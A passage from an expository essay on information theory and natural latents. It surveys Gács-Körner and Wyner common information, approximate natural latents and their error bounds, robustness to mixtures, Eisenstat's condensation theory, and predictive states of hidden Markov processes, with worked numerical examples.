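Now suppose that every entry in the table is positive, however small. Take any two colours x₁ and x₁′ and any height x₂. Both colours can occur with x₂, so f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = f₁(x₁′). This means f₁ has the same value for every colour, so every redundant latent is constant. A constant mediates only if the observables are independent. Two correlated variables therefore have no exact natural latent if every combination of their values is possible.

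Letting the latent be partly random does not avoid this. *A visual guide to natural latents* uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which the latent may involve chance but X₁ must add nothing about it once we know X₂, and vice versa. For every possible pair of values this gives

P(λ | x₁) = P(λ | x₁, x₂) = P(λ | x₂)

By the same reasoning as before, each value of the latent has the same probability throughout a block. If the table has no zeros, these probabilities are the same everywhere, so the latent is unrelated to the data. In a forum version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell note that, in the exact case, it is easy to show that if a random natural latent exists, a non-random one does too. They thought they had proved the same for approximate latents, but found a fatal flaw in the proof and now list the problem as open.

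### Three measures of what two variables share

Information theorists studied nearly the same conditions fifty years ago. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces the subject with two sets of images, one of aeroplanes against a blue sky and the other of unicorns against a blue sky. Intuitively, the two sets have the sky in common, and the amount of information they share should be the number of bits needed to describe it. This idea has two standard extensions to arbitrary pairs of variables.

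In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner proposed a measure of common information, K. It is the entropy of the most detailed variable that two observers can each compute from what they see, with no chance of disagreement. For a finite table, that variable is the block label W, so K = H(W).

Aaron Wyner proposed the other in 1975. Suppose two separate machines have to generate X₁ and X₂ with the right correlation. Each machine has its own source of randomness, and both receive the same string of random bits. Wyner's common information, C, is the number of shared bits they need per pair when they generate a long sequence of pairs. It equals the smallest amount of information that any mediator carries about the observables:

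C = min I(X₁, X₂; Λ), over all Λ that mediate between X₁ and X₂

Mutual information, I, lies between the two:

K ≤ I ≤ C

The left inequality follows from splitting the mutual information into a part that the block label carries and a part that it leaves unexplained:

I(X₁; X₂) = H(W) + I(X₁; X₂ | W)

The last term is never negative, so K can't exceed I. The term is zero exactly when W mediates, so K equals I exactly when a natural latent exists. The right inequality holds because a mediator must contain all the information X₁ gives about X₂, so it has at least I bits.

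When a natural latent exists, it is a mediator that carries exactly I bits, and the three measures K, I and C are equal. Wang and colleagues also give the converse, that if C equals I, then K does too. In the field of flowers, all three are 1 bit, which is the entropy of the species.

Wang and colleagues needed this result for a cryptography problem in which two parties want to generate a correlated pair of values, one each, without either learning more about the other's value than its own reveals. Parties who can only exchange ordinary messages can do this if and only if the three measures agree. When the measures agree, the parties openly choose a block, and then each privately draws a value from it. The block is a natural latent, so both parties can know it without learning anything extra about each other's values.

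### Noisy bits and noisy thermometers

Let X₁ and X₂ be fair bits that agree 99% of the time. Each of the two matching combinations has probability 0.495, and each of the other two has probability 0.005. All four combinations have nonzero probability, so K = 0.

The mutual information is 1 bit minus the entropy of a 1% chance of disagreement, or 0.92 bits. Wyner's formula for C, quoted in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019), gives 0.99 bits. The smallest mediator is a hidden fair bit that each observer receives with an independent error rate of about 0.5%, so the observed bits disagree 1% of the time. When they disagree, the hidden bit is completely uncertain, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.01 bits by which C falls short of 1. The hidden bit isn't redundant, because redundancy requires certainty and each observer can guess it with only 99.5%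 accuracy.

Having many such pairs doesn't help. Suppose each observer receives one bit from each of a million independent pairs, and the two want to agree on a single fair bit without communicating. Hans Witsenhausen proved that they can't do better than both reporting, say, the first bit, so they still disagree at least 1% of the time. They can't average away the noise, because that requires repeated readings of the same hidden bit, and each pair is independent of the others.

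A similar problem arises with two thermometers in the same room. Suppose the room's temperature is normally distributed with variance 0.9, and each thermometer adds an independent normal error with variance 0.1. The two readings then have a correlation ρ of 0.9. Sula and Gastpar give these formulas for normal variables:

I = ½ log₂ 1/(1 − ρ²) and C = ½ log₂ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.9, the mutual information is 1.2 bits and Wyner's common information is 2.1 bits. The room's temperature is a mediator that attains the 2.1-bit minimum, but neither thermometer determines it exactly. K is zero because an exact shared variable would require a function of one reading to have a correlation of 1 with a function of the other, and no such pair has a correlation above 0.9.

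Better thermometers don't close the gap. C exceeds I by log₂(1 + ρ), which approaches 1 bit as the correlation approaches 1. The table includes a pair with a correlation of 0.999:

| Pair of variables | K (bits) | I (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and height of a flower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bits that agree 99% of the time | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Normal variables with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
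| Normal variables with correlation 0.999 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

These examples show why Gács and Körner titled their paper *Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information*. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes a more extreme case, in which K is zero because the nonzero entries connect the whole table, even though deleting a few improbable entries would split it into many substantial blocks.

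### Random tables, conservation laws and copying

A 2026 post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, concludes that exact natural latents are "measure-zero objects". A set has measure zero if a random draw has probability zero of landing in it, as with a random point in a square and the square's diagonal.

This is correct for probability tables. A four-by-four table has 15 free entries, because the 16 probabilities must add up to one. The independent tables form a 6-dimensional surface, and the tables with the block pattern of the flowers form a 5-dimensional one. If we draw the entries at random from a smooth distribution, the table will almost surely have no zeros and some correlation, so it will have no exact natural latent.

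But the probabilities in a table come from mechanisms, not random draws, and some mechanisms produce exact zeros or exact independence. Tables in which the two variables are independent also have measure zero, yet dice rolled in different cities are independent because nothing connects them.

Conservation laws are one source of zeros. Suppose someone removes a random card from a deck of 52. Alice looks through the remaining cards, a dealer shuffles them perfectly, and then Bob looks through them. Both can tell which card is missing, and given the missing card, the order Alice saw gives no information about the order Bob sees. The missing card is therefore an exact natural latent. It takes 5.7 bits to specify, while each observer sees about 226 bits. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern, in which a process preserves one component of its state and scrambles the rest.

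In this example, conservation provides only the redundancy, and mediation depends on the shuffle. In classical physics, the complete state of an isolated gas determines its complete state an hour later, and vice versa. The natural latent between the two times is therefore the entire microscopic state, which is exact but not compact.

Copying can also create exact shared latents. For example, two printed copies of a novel contain the same words but have unrelated smudges and paper fibres. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*: if two observations share some factors, their other factors are independent, and each observation determines its own factors, then the Gács-Körner variable consists of the shared factors. Under these conditions, the variable is also a natural latent.

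Kleinman and colleagues tested a neural network on pairs of computer-generated images built in this way. Both images in a pair showed an object with the same size, shape and viewing angle, but the colours of the object, wall and floor varied independently. The 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles gave the images 8.9 bits in common. The part of the network's representation reserved for common information contained about 8.5 of those bits and almost nothing about the colours. So at least when the data have an exact shared latent, a network can come close to finding it from samples. The experiment doesn't measure how often natural images have one, because the researchers built the shared factors into the data.

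The 2026 series focuses on normal variables, which never have exact zeros, although its *Introduction* says that the universe is "not even approximately jointly Gaussian". According to a footnote in the later post, the advantage of exact agreement may help explain why minds and other systems use discrete codes, such as symbolic language and the genetic code.

Discrete codes make errors rare but don't usually make them impossible. If a copying machine gets one bit in a trillion wrong, the mutual information between a bit and its copy is only about 40 trillionths of a bit short of 1 bit, but K is still exactly zero. Wang and colleagues point out that K is discontinuous in this way, while C changes smoothly with the probabilities. Physical copying therefore rarely meets the exact conditions, though it can come too close for anyone to notice the difference.

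## Coin flips and gases: approximate shared latents and their errors

Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short of being natural by giving each condition an error in bits. For two observables, the errors of a latent Λ are

- I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) for mediation, the information that the observables still give about each other when Λ is known;
- H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) for redundancy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who sees only one observable.

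The theorem that every mediator determines every redundant latent then becomes an inequality. If Λ has mediation error ε, and R has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂,

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂

In the language of mutual information, which *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* adopts, we can prove this in three steps:

1. H(R | Λ) is the sum of I(R; X₁ | Λ) and H(R | X₁, Λ). The second term is at most ε₁, because knowing Λ as well as X₁ can only reduce uncertainty.
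2. I(R; X₁ | Λ) is at most I(R, X₂; X₁ | Λ), which is the sum of I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) and I(R; X₁ | X₂, Λ).
3. The first of these terms is ε. The second is at most ε₂, because X₁ can't remove more uncertainty about R than X₂ leaves.

Two natural latents whose errors are all below 0.01 bits therefore determine each other to within 0.03 bits.

### The majority side of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

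If R is the median of the first batch, the first batch determines it exactly. Given only the second batch, R has an average entropy of 0.058 bits. Almost all of this entropy comes from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips estimates the bias to within about 0.03, so if the bias is further than that from one half, the medians of the two batches almost certainly agree. The bias has a 6% chance of being within 0.03 of one half, and in that range R has up to one bit of entropy, which gives roughly 0.06 bits overall.

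The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the first batch's error as zero lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

The median is redundant, but it is a poor mediator. The two batches share 3.9 bits of information, and the median leaves 2.9 of them unexplained, because a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time have the same median. A finer latent explains more. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and use the interval that contains the first batch's share of heads:

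| Number of intervals | Redundancy error for the second batch (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Adding boundaries reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error, because the two batches can disagree at each one. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die "to reasonable precision" as a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 rolls. The table gives a rough idea of what precision is reasonable for the coin. With sixteen intervals, both errors are below one bit, but neither is close to zero.

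### Dice, gases and slow changes

Suppose we roll a die with an unknown bias 1,000 times and treat each roll as a separate observable. The rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it. This is a weaker kind of redundancy, since a single roll gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound also grows with the number of observables, so it is poor for 1,000 of them. If we instead group the rolls into two observables, the first 500 and the last 500, each gives a good estimate of the bias on its own.

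The exact frequencies in all 1,000 rolls are a bad mediator when used as the latent, because anyone who knows them and 999 of the rolls can work out the remaining roll. Grouping the rolls doesn't fix this. For example, if a fair coin is flipped 1,000 times, someone who knows the total number of heads can subtract the number in the first half to get the number in the second half. The halves share about 5 bits of information given the total, but none given the bias.

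A bias drawn at random from the posterior given all the rolls works as a latent. It has exactly the same statistical relationship to the rolls as the true bias, so the rolls are independent given it. The randomness of the draw hides the last digits of the frequencies, which would otherwise reveal the missing roll.

In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent over separate regions. The speeds of the molecules in one cubic millimetre of air determine the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree, and any other cubic millimetre gives nearly the same value. Collisions scramble everything else, so regions that aren't too close together are approximately independent given the temperature. The regions have to be large enough, since one molecule's speed gives almost no information about the temperature. The gas also has to be in equilibrium, because a room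 with a radiator at one end has no single temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell's last example is a process that changes on two very different timescales. A fly in a two-room flat could be such a process if it crosses a room in seconds but changes rooms only about once a week, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each minute. The fly is in the same room at noon and ten minutes later with probability 0.999, so its position at either time determines its room at the other to within 0.011 bits. Given the room, its exact position at noon gives almost no further information about its position ten minutes later. The room is therefore an approximate natural latent between the two positions.

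Whether the room is a natural latent depends on the delay. After a tenth of a second, the fly is still near where it started, so the room doesn't explain the correlation between its earlier and later positions. After a month, the fly is about equally likely to be in either room, so we can't infer from its position where it started. The room works as a natural latent for delays from minutes to hours, which is the kind of plateau Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for.

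### How small both errors can be

The trade-off in the coin table comes partly from the sharp boundaries between intervals. To see how much of it is unavoidable, we can allow latents that involve chance and use the weaker form of redundancy from the previous section. The redundancy errors are then

r₁ = I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and r₂ = I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)

Each is the information about Λ that an observer lacks and would gain from seeing the other observable. Let m be the mediation error. The chain rule for mutual information gives

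r₁ + r₂ = I(X₁, X₂; Λ) − I(X₁; X₂) + m

for any latent and any distribution. A latent therefore has redundancy errors to the extent that it carries more information than the observables share, or leaves some of what they share unexplained. If it leaves nothing unexplained, the two redundancy errors add up to at least C − I, the gap between Wyner's common information and mutual information.

For two normal variables with correlation ρ, such as readings from two thermometers in the same room, this gap is log₂(1 + ρ). So if the latent explains the whole correlation, at least one thermometer has an error of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more. If we accept a mediation error of m bits, the limit falls to

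½ log₂ (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρₘ), where ρₘ = √(1 − 2^(−2m))

Here ρₘ is the correlation between two normal variables that share m bits. The formula follows from Sula and Gastpar's solution to a version of Wyner's problem that allows some leftover dependence. It applies to every latent, including non-normal ones, and some latent attains it with equal errors for the two thermometers.

| Correlation | Shared information (bits) | Redundancy error with full mediation | Smallest error when all three are equal |
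|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Allowing a small tolerance reduces the redundancy error considerably. When the thermometers have a correlation of 0.9, leaving 0.05 bits of their shared information unexplained (about 4%) reduces the error from 0.46 to 0.30.

At a correlation of 0.3, a latent that explains all of the correlation between two thermometers gives each observer an error larger, in bits, than the information the thermometers share, so it is of little use. As the thermometers improve, the shared information grows without limit, while the balanced error never exceeds 0.21 bits. At high correlation, the errors of approximate natural latents are therefore small relative to the shared information, even though they do not shrink in absolute terms.

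The error under full mediation rises towards half a bit as the thermometers improve, but is zero if they agree perfectly. The coin has the same half-bit error, because two batches of flips estimate the bias with half the variance of one batch, and halving the variance adds half a bit of precision however long the batches are. Temperature and bias are continuous, so more data only moves the disagreement to later decimal places. For two bits that usually agree, the error instead shrinks towards zero as they agree more often. One bit can serve as the latent, with an error of 0.08 bits if they agree 99% of the time and 0.01 bits if they agree 99.9%.

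### From a noisy latent to a deterministic one

A drawback of the weaker form of redundancy is that it permits irrelevant randomness. In the flower field, we could append a million coin flips to the species label. Neither colour nor height gives any information about the flips, so the longer latent still satisfies the weaker conditions exactly. Two such noisy latents need not determine each other. The stricter measure H(Λ | Xᵢ) excludes these additions because it counts all the uncertainty about Λ that remains once Xᵢ is known.

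Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good noisy latent exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good, and offered $500 for a proof. The conjecture is easy to prove in some cases. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that if a latent is a function of X₁ and X₂ together, H(Λ | X₁) can't exceed H(X₂ | X₁). So if each observable nearly determines the other, any function of the pair is nearly redundant. In other cases, the natural approach is to discard the latent's noisiest digits, as the intervals did for the coin, but it is hard to show that some cut-off always keeps both errors small.

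In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had a proof, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw that invalidated it. Wentworth and Lorell had replaced the latent with a new random draw based on only one of the observables, then merged values of this new latent until that observable determined it. The first step relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was supposed to show that such a draw increases the errors at most ninefold.

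A year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, announced a new one. Lorell had spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For any two observables with finitely many values and any noisy latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables with

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ K · [ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ]

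where K is the same constant for every distribution. This settles the question that the two had listed as open.

The first proof gave K = 1,771. Contributors in the comments reduced it to 698 and then to 96, again with Lean proofs, and one of them showed that K can't be below 1.948. With K = 96, a noisy latent with total error 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with total error below 0.1 bits. This guarantee is useless for the thermometers because it allows errors much larger than the information the thermometers share. The smallest valid K may be much lower than 96. In the coin example, the bias has noisy errors of about 1 bit in total, and the sixteen intervals have deterministic errors of about 1.3 bits.

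The comments also include a proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. One commenter wanted to find a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the noisy one, and to bound only its redundancy error, but this stronger conjecture is false. A counterexample, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, uses two bits that agree 99% of the time. The noisy latent reveals the first bit with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank, so it explains 1% of what the bits share and has a redundancy error of only 0.0008 bits. A constant latent explains none of what they share, so its mediation error is slightly too high, and any other deterministic latent has at least 100 times the redundancy error of the noisy one. If slightly more mediation error is allowed, the constant is acceptable and the counterexample no longer works.

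### Nearly the same predictions, very different latents

The guarantee that one agent can translate another's latents holds only if the two agents make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that if their predictions differ even slightly, their natural latents can be completely different.

Suppose a channel receives a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, in which case its output is random and unrelated to the input. Otherwise, she expects it to copy the input perfectly. Bob reverses these probabilities. The relative entropy between their distributions is about 50 bits in each direction, tiny compared with the two million bits they are predicting, because it takes 50 bits of evidence to move one agent to the other's view.

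Alice can use X₁ itself as her latent. It mediates exactly, and the only error is that X₁ can't be recovered from X₂ if the channel is broken. That has probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and loses a million bits, so the expected error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are natural to an extremely good approximation, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

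If we make the channel longer and the tiny probability smaller, the errors can get arbitrarily close to zero while the difference between the latents keeps growing. So a small relative entropy between two agents does not guarantee that their natural latents are similar.

Several readers doubted that this is a defect. One argued that a small amount of evidence should often change how people divide up a system, as when a single clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. Another expected sudden changes of this kind, like phase transitions, but hoped they occur only at rare points. Some also doubted the measure. Alice and Bob are close in relative entropy, yet they make opposite predictions about almost everything the channel does. Agents trained on slightly different data probably don't differ in this way.

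That last objection seems strong to me, since observing the channel would end the disagreement. If the first 100 output bits match the input, the evidence for copying is 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and Bob becomes almost certain of it. The example is more worrying for conditions that neither agent has observed, because they have no such evidence there.

Readers also suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis, rather than a single latent for the whole mixture. Wentworth and Lorell instead choose the latent more carefully. Each agent redraws X₁ given X₂, and X₂ given X₁, and uses the redrawn pair as the latent. Bob's pair is almost always pure noise, but has a tiny chance of containing the real message. The agents still disagree about which values of the latent are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits about what each value implies for the data.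 In an addendum, Wentworth and Lorell prove a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound, which they call mediocre, worsens in proportion to the number of variables.

### Latents that survive a change of weights

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) considers a single mixture of several distributions instead of comparing two agents. Its motivating question is what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property. Suppose a latent has error ε over the mixture, and small changes to the mixture's weights don't change the mediation error to first order. Then the same latent is natural for each component, with error at most ε/α, where α is that component's weight.

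The redundancy error over the mixture is at least the weighted average of the components' redundancy errors, so no component can contribute more than ε to that average. Mediation needs the extra condition on the weights because mixing can hide a component's correlations or create new ones.

A reader gave an example that the post's author endorsed. A trading firm averages several models of the stock market and finds that "market factors" explain the correlations between share prices. It can estimate these factors from either half of an alphabetical list of the shares. If this remains true when the firm changes the models' weights, then every model must include market factors. The result would not hold if one of the models produced random prices.

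Because the bound divides by α, a component with a weight of one half has at most twice the mixture's error, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about one with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. In Alice's case, the bound for the broken channel is a million bits, which is exactly her latent's error there.

### Condensation: many latents instead of one

Even agents with identical predictions may have no single natural latent to share. For example, all three newspapers print the headline, but only two print the article. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation uses a separate latent for each group of observables.

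*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) introduces the theory by comparing it with Shannon's problem of encoding a whole dataset in as few bits as possible. In condensation, the reader may need only part of the data, so it matters how the information is divided up. *Condensation and Relevance* compares compression to squashing everything together and condensation to sorting information into droplets, so that answering a typical question takes only a few of them.

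Suppose the headline takes 100 bits, the article takes 10,000, and each newspaper has 1,000 bits of its own advertisements. The shortest possible compressed file of all three newspapers takes 13,100 bits. But if its parts can't be separated, someone who wants only the third newspaper has to read the entire file, although that newspaper contains just 1,100 bits. If the headline, the article and each set of advertisements have separate files, the total is still 13,100 bits, but that reader needs only the headline file and the file of the third newspaper's advertisements.

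Eisenstat's theory scores an arrangement in this way for every group of observables. The score is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to at least one member of the group, counting for each latent only what it adds to the more widely shared ones. Entropy is the right measure of size because the shortest code for a variable has an average length close to its entropy (Harwood, 2026, *Condensation*). The score is never lower than the entropy of the group itself. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every group, as they are for the newspapers.

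*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) states Eisenstat's main theorems. A perfect condensation exists exactly when some arrangement of latents meets two conditions:

- Each latent can be read off any single observable to which it contributes.
- The latents and observables satisfy the independence conditions of a Bayes net in which arrows run from latents for larger groups to latents for smaller ones.

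The agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same data. In either condensation, any group's latent and the latents of all larger groups containing it together determine the corresponding latents in the other. The individual latents may still differ. For example, one archivist could store the article in a code whose key is the headline, while another stores it as plain text. Either archivist could translate between the two article files with the headline, but not without it.

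For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat proves a weaker result. Recovering a concept from the other condensation may also require latents for some nearby groups, because information can leak between neighbouring files. The remaining uncertainty depends on how far the scores are from perfect and how badly the independence conditions fail.

Natural latents are a special case. If a set of observables has a natural latent with error ε, then making it the only shared latent and leaving all remaining detail to the individual observables gives a condensation with error at most 2ε. Conversely, given a good condensation, all the latents that contribute to at least two members of a group of observables together form an approximate natural latent for that group, though recovering it may take all but one of the members. If the group has almost no shared information besides what all its members share,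 the latent meets the stronger condition that any single member is enough to recover it.

The *Summary* also applies the theory to 36 points in the plane, which form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two pairs. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones describes the whole data set efficiently, but it scores badly on small groups because a late point depends on everything before it. A model with latents for the common shape, the centre of each pair and the centre of each cluster scores much better. Its scores are imperfect because one point only approximately determines the centre of its cluster.

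Perfect condensation is as fragile as an exact natural latent, because it also requires each observable to determine the shared latents with certainty. The theory also doesn't guarantee a short list of concepts. Thirty-six points have almost 69 billion possible groups, and the clustering model is compact only because the latents for nearly all of those groups are empty.

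## Hidden-state processes: how large a summary prediction needs

Bialek and colleagues found that most of a long record is useless for predicting what comes next. But an observer who can't see the state of the system producing the record often still has to remember much more information about the past than the past provides about the future.

A hidden Markov process is a machine that moves at random among a number of hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The probabilities for the next state and symbol depend only on the current state, and the observer sees only the symbols. The best the observer can do is to keep a belief state, a list of probabilities b(1), …, b(N) for the N hidden states given all the symbols so far. When a symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

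b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i)·P(j, x | i) / Σᵢₖ b(i)·P(k, x | i)

Here P(j, x | i) is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The N probabilities in the belief state add up to one, so it has N − 1 dimensions however long the record is. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) credits David Blackwell with formally introducing belief states more than half a century ago.

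A predictive state is a set of pasts that all give the same probabilities for every future. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, note that the predictive state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. Any two observers who predict perfectly with as little memory as possible must therefore store the same information, up to relabelling. Pasts share a predictive state whenever they lead to the same belief about the hidden state, and usually only then.

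### Counting ones

One example is a machine with two hidden states, A and B. In state A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, with equal probability.

A 0 reveals that the machine is now in A. Suppose n ones follow. The machine may have stayed in A throughout, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps and emitted only ones since, and each of these n histories also has probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that it is now in B is therefore

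n/(n + 1)

and the next symbol is a 0 with half that probability. This is 0 just after a 0, 1/4 after a single 1, 1/3 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. Each n gives a different prediction, so a two-state machine has infinitely many predictive states.

The observer loses track because state A emits a 1 whether the machine stays or moves. If the current state and the symbol always determined the next state, an observer who learned the state would know it from then on, and N predictive states would be enough.

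Although n has no upper limit, long runs of ones are rare. The observer's count equals n with probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺², so its entropy is 2.71 bits, as reported in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). The machine's own state has an entropy of 1 bit. The past contains only 0.15 bits of information about the future, according to Marzen and Crutchfield's formula for processes of this type. Exact prediction therefore requires storing about 18 times as much information as the past contains about the future.

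Most of that memory goes on distinguishing counts whose predictions are nearly the same. An observer can save it by treating all counts above some limit alike:

| Counter stops at | Memory states | Bits stored | Bits lost per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.00005 |
| No limit | Infinitely many | 2.71 | 0 |

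The loss is the uncertainty about the next symbol beyond the 0.678 bits that remain even with the best possible prediction. Remembering only whether the last symbol was a 0 removes 92% of this loss.

### Beliefs that form a fractal

Unlike the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, the predictive states of most hidden Markov processes are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, could contain them all. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) shows that the beliefs about the hidden state typically form a fractal, a set with detail at every scale.

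A lamp with two hidden states, P and Q, shows how this happens. It flashes red 60% of the time in state P and 40% of the time in state Q, and otherwise flashes green. After a red flash, the lamp is set to Q with probability 2/3. After a green flash, it is set to P with probability 2/3. In the remaining third of cases, its state doesn't change.

An observer who has just seen red gives P a probability of at most 1/3, and one who has just seen green gives it at least 2/3, so we can work out the last colour from the observer's belief in P. We can then run Bayes' rule backwards to find the previous belief, and from that the colour before, and so on. A single number between 0 and 1 therefore encodes the colour of every flash so far. The probability that the next flash is red is 0.4 plus 0.2 times the belief in P, so different records always give different predictions, and the smallest exact summary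 is the entire record.

This is the digit trick from earlier sections, except that here it follows from Bayes' rule without anyone designing the encoding. The lamp has an exact summary consisting of just one number, but no exact summary takes fewer bits than the data itself.

Approximate prediction needs a much smaller summary. Each flash at least halves the effect of any earlier difference in belief, so someone who remembers only the last ten colours can work out the correct belief to within 0.001. Their predictions are worse than perfect ones by less than a millionth of a bit per flash.

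Since the exact number of bits is infinite, Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast it grows with precision. Storing a belief to within ε takes roughly

d · log₂(1/ε) bits

where d, the information dimension of the set of beliefs, is at most N − 1. When there are two hidden states and the belief always reveals the last symbol, d is the new information per symbol divided by the average number of bits of precision by which an update shrinks old differences. The lamp produces about 0.99 bits per flash and shrinks differences by about 1.67 bits, so d is about 0.6. Ten binary digits of precision take about six bits of memory.

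Different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same predictions. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a two-state example whose beliefs form the Cantor set, the fractal left after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The example has only one predictive state, because its symbols are fair coin flips whatever the hidden state. The lamp would also have only one if both its states flashed red half the time. Jurgens and Crutchfield consider such cases rare.

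For processes with more hidden states, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, estimate the dimension by counting how many small boxes the beliefs occupy. In one of their processes, each of three states emits its own favoured symbol 60% of the time and each of the other two symbols 20% of the time. The estimated dimension is 1.8 or 1.9 out of a maximum of 2, depending on how often the state changes. They also argue that the memory needed grows no faster than this dimension times the logarithm of one over the prediction loss. With a dimension of 1.9, halving an already small loss requires at most about two more bits.

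These results support compact summaries only if the number of hidden states is small. A belief about a machine with a million hidden states can have 999,999 dimensions, and the results don't reduce that number. The hidden state of a physical system is often its complete microscopic state, so the finite dimension of a belief doesn't by itself show that physical systems have compact summaries.

### Parity, and what the future reveals

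The last few symbols can be a poor summary. In the Even Process, a standard example, 1s always come in runs of even length. Perfect prediction requires only one fact, whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. But someone who sees only a short stretch of 1s can't tell where the run began. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) calculates that eight past and eight future symbols are needed to capture 90% of the information shared by the past and future. Three past and two future symbols, lengths used in earlier work, capture 27%.

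The parity is also an exact natural latent between the past and the future. It can be found from the past alone, by counting the ones since the last 0, or from the future alone, by counting the ones before the next 0. Given the parity, the past and the future are independent.

Conditioning on the count in the earlier example also makes the past and future independent, but someone who sees only the future can recover just 0.15 of the count's 2.71 bits. The count is therefore an exact mediator with a redundancy error of 2.56 bits. So a process can have a small, exact summary for prediction that is almost useless as a latent shared between the past and the future.

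### What five states can learn

In *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013), Strelioff and Crutchfield tested how well small models do on the machine that counts ones. They generated 131,072 symbols and calculated the probability of each of 36,660 candidate machines, none with more than five states. All the candidates were wrong, since an exact predictor needs infinitely many states. Strelioff and Crutchfield still estimated the uncertainty per symbol at 0.6788 bits, close to the true value of 0.6779.

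The data did not determine which machine to use. The most probable candidate had a probability of only 8.5%, and four others were almost as probable. The estimate of the uncertainty kept improving with more data, but the estimated amount of memory did not stabilize in the same way.

Learners with limited memory could therefore predict almost equally well and still divide up the past differently, like the two observers of the twice-flipped coin. The experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to translate between the five leading machines, which may be close variants of each other.

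### The Kalman filter

When the hidden state is a continuous quantity, such as a position, a belief about it is a probability density, which generally can't be described by a finite list of numbers. The main exception is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects.

Suppose a position is multiplied by C at each step and then changes by a normally distributed amount with variance σ². An instrument reports the position with a normal error of variance 1. If the observer's belief starts out normal, it stays normal, so a mean m and a variance s² describe it completely. After a reading y, the update is

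P = C²s² + σ²

new m = (C·m + P·y)/(1 + P), new s² = P/(1 + P)

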